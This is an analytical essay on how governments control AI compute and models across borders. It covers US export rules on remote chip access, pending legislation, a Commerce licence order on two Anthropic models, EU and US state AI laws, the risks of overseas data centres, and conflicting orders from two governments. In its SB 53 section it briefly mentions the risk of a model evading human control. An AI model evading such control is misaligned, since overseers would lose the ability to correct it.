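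The rule also shows how little the United States can do directly about chips it has already exported. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat may be enough, because at the recent growth rate of AI capacity, a country that received no new chips for a year would end up with less than a third of the capacity it would have had if it had kept up.

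This threat only works while a data centre needs American technology. Huawei's chips and smuggling could both weaken it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits. If customers can't easily disable this software, a supplier can enforce conditions inside a foreign data centre without anyone visiting it.

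### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule's legal basis is somewhat awkward, because the Commerce Department said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule narrows this position without fully reversing it. The department still controls the movement of chips, but it now asks what a data centre will do with them.

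The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control remote access itself. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled chip over a network from another location. This seems to include chips in the United States. The November rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster in Texas, because the rule covers overseas data centres and the company exports nothing.

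The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Congressional Record). The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, which already had a similar bill, *S. 3519* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Senator Dave McCormick and three colleagues. By early December 2026, the Senate had passed neither bill.

Much of what the bill aims to do may become law through the annual defence bill instead. On December 3, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip-control measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that one of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, in wording that McCormick supports. Congress has passed a defence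 bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law, but it was not yet law.

The Senate bill covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A Chinese developer could instead train the same model on a managed service, where the cloud company also runs the training software, so IAPS recommends that the bill cover these services too. It estimates that remote access could increase China's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026, if reports of what Chinese companies are renting are correct.

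The House version also appears to cover finished software that people use over the internet. That could give the Commerce Department clear authority over who may use an American AI model, wherever the model runs.

### An export control on two AI models

The department had already tried to use such authority in June 2026, when it told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a licence to export or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic withdrew the models after the June 12 order and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

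The letter would have applied equally whether Anthropic ran the models in Indiana or Ireland, because it was addressed to a company in San Francisco and concerned the people who would receive the models. The government didn't need to find a data centre or cut off its power, because Anthropic controlled access to every copy it was offering to customers.

The legal basis was much less clear. IAPS notes that the letter relied on rules about foreign military and intelligence users and described an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States. When someone in Berlin asks a chatbot a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on the server. Under the department's old position on cloud software, that was not an export. Anthropic still shut off access to the models, so it seems to have read the letter as covering remote use.

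This is a rare example of a government quickly halting the use of a leading AI model, but the method would not work on every developer. A Chinese company could ignore a similar letter unless it needed American chips or customers. If a developer had already published its model's weights, other people's copies would keep running after it stopped its own service. The letter restricted who could receive the models rather than requiring Anthropic to make them safer.

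### Access to customers

A government can still regulate sales when neither the chips nor the developer is within its borders. The EU does this through its AI Act, which applies wherever the developer trained the model. The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. ByteDance's planned Malaysian site could perform that many operations in less than four days.

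Companies that offer these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the physical infrastructure they depend on. A developer that keeps its model in Texas therefore has to secure the building there to sell the model in Germany. EU officials would need American permission to inspect the site, but they can demand documents from the developer, restrict sales of the model, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

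California's SB 53 defines which developers it covers mainly by their computing power use, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

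Under these laws, the EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. California has other ways to put pressure on a company based there, since the company's managers and staff live in the state and the law protects employees who report dangers.

Market rules are weakest before a model's release. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development on a model before that point. Its preamble says that a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A developer in Texas could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months without any obligations under the Act. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could cause an accident.

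California's SB 53 covers some of this gap. It requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. But the state does not approve internal use in advance, and developers don't have to publish a safety report on a model until they release the model.

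A company can also avoid a market rule by staying out of the market. A Chinese developer that sells only in China has no obligations under the AI Act, and a government laboratory may have no customers. If a foreign developer with no European assets puts a model online for anyone to download, the EU can impose a fine but may never collect it, and European users could keep running the copies they already had.

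### Should frontier sites be built abroad?

American officials disagree about how much of the most advanced AI computing should leave the country. Supporters of building abroad point to power shortages and growing local opposition at home. Gulf governments also have money to invest, and foreign customers get faster responses from nearby servers. If an American company runs the site, the United States keeps its authority over the operator as well as its control over the chip supply. Richardson and colleagues suggest that authority over operators may become more valuable if other countries learn to do without American chips, and that American policymakers could encourage companies to keep operating important sites abroad.

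Supporters also argue that countries will turn to China if the United States refuses to supply them. The 775-project study offers little evidence that many had done so by 2024. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up only about 1% of the investment outside the United States and China, although the researchers think they missed some Chinese projects. The investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator was entirely Chinese in only eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, and entirely American in 26.

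The best-known recent argument against building data centres abroad comes from the war with Iran, in which Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, power failures and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted a site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Stronger buildings and air defences would help, but Brookings doubts they could reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, and no agreement with a host country can guarantee a site's safety.

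Brookings also warns that spies could steal model weights, that a host country could legally demand data or changes to how a site operates, and that the United States could come to depend on its hosts. A host could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it considers that much concentration unlikely for AI data centres. About three-quarters of AI compute is still in the United States, so dependence is more of a concern for future construction than for existing sites.

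The Brookings paper sets out questions for a nine-month project with funding from Google's charitable arm. It does not estimate how likely any of these harms is. It recommends deciding which work can safely go to which country, instead of accepting or rejecting all foreign sites. One option is to keep training and unreleased models at home and serve customers from foreign sites. That would reduce the damage from an attack on a single site but do less to prevent theft, because the foreign sites would still hold copies of released models.

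The American conditions protect American technology, but a host that accepts them has less say over who may use a data centre on its own land. It may still find this worthwhile, because local projects often struggle. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks for 12% of the projects in their study and 30% of those in Malaysia. They suggest that governments decide early how much effort they are willing to put into negotiating over competing legal claims.

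A host country that offers money and electricity can ask for something in return. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft of the UAE agreement reserved a fifth of the chips for G42 and the rest for American companies. Such a deal would give the UAE computing power for its own use, even though American companies would run most of the sites. The UAE could also ask for the right to send inspectors, or for a promise that the operator will report accidents to local officials as quickly as to American ones.

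### When two governments give conflicting orders

An operator can often obey two governments at once. If the home state requires tighter security than the host state, the operator can meet the stricter standard, and it can report incidents to both governments. Conflicts arise when one government forbids what the other requires.

| Home state's order | Host's order | Can the operator obey both? |
|---|---|---|
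| Meet a strict security standard | Meet a weaker one | Yes, by meeting the strict one |
| Report an incident | Report the same incident | Yes, unless one government demands secrecy |
| Hand over records of a training run | Keep those records in the country | No |
| Stop serving a customer | Keep serving that customer | No |

No major public case has involved an order to halt an AI model, but companies that handle data and communications have faced these conflicts for years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. SWIFT kept copies of its data in the United States, so it had to comply. In 2006, Belgium's privacy regulator concluded that SWIFT had broken European law by complying.

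At the end of 2009, SWIFT reorganised its network and stopped storing messages sent within Europe on its American servers. The US Treasury then needed European cooperation to get them. Under an agreement that took effect in August 2010, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request before SWIFT hands over any data. Moving the data gave Europe the stronger position, because the United States had authority over SWIFT's American site but not over its headquarters.

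American law can reach data that Microsoft stores abroad. In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not apply in Ireland. Congress ended the dispute in 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled, by passing the CLOUD Act, which covers data on foreign servers. The law also allows agreements with other governments, such as those with Britain and Australia. In some cases, a provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would break a partner country's law.

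American sanctions came into conflict with EU law in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, a sanctioned Iranian bank. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that this law applied even if no American official had ordered the company to act. But it also told the German court to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses. Telekom's parent company earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

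An AI operator given conflicting orders by two governments would probably obey the one that could do it more harm. Suppose the United States told an American company to cut off a dangerous customer at a 100-megawatt data centre in the Gulf, and the host government told it to keep serving that customer. The host could seize a site that cost about $4.4 billion. The United States could punish the whole company and stop its chip deliveries elsewhere, which would be far worse for an operator with dozens of sites. A local operator with one data centre and no plans to expand might obey the host instead.

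In such a dispute, the government that wants the work to stop has an advantage. The United States could block the operator's access to new chips, and a developer can quickly turn off a model, as Anthropic's case shows. A host that wanted the work to continue would need either the developer's cooperation or a usable copy of the model and engineers who can run it.

Governments can also put pressure on each other before an operator has to choose between conflicting orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supply. Malaysia's government told its data centres to follow the American rule, which spared them such a conflict. ByteDance may still face conflicting orders, because China could forbid it to give American officials the information they want before they approve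 a licence.
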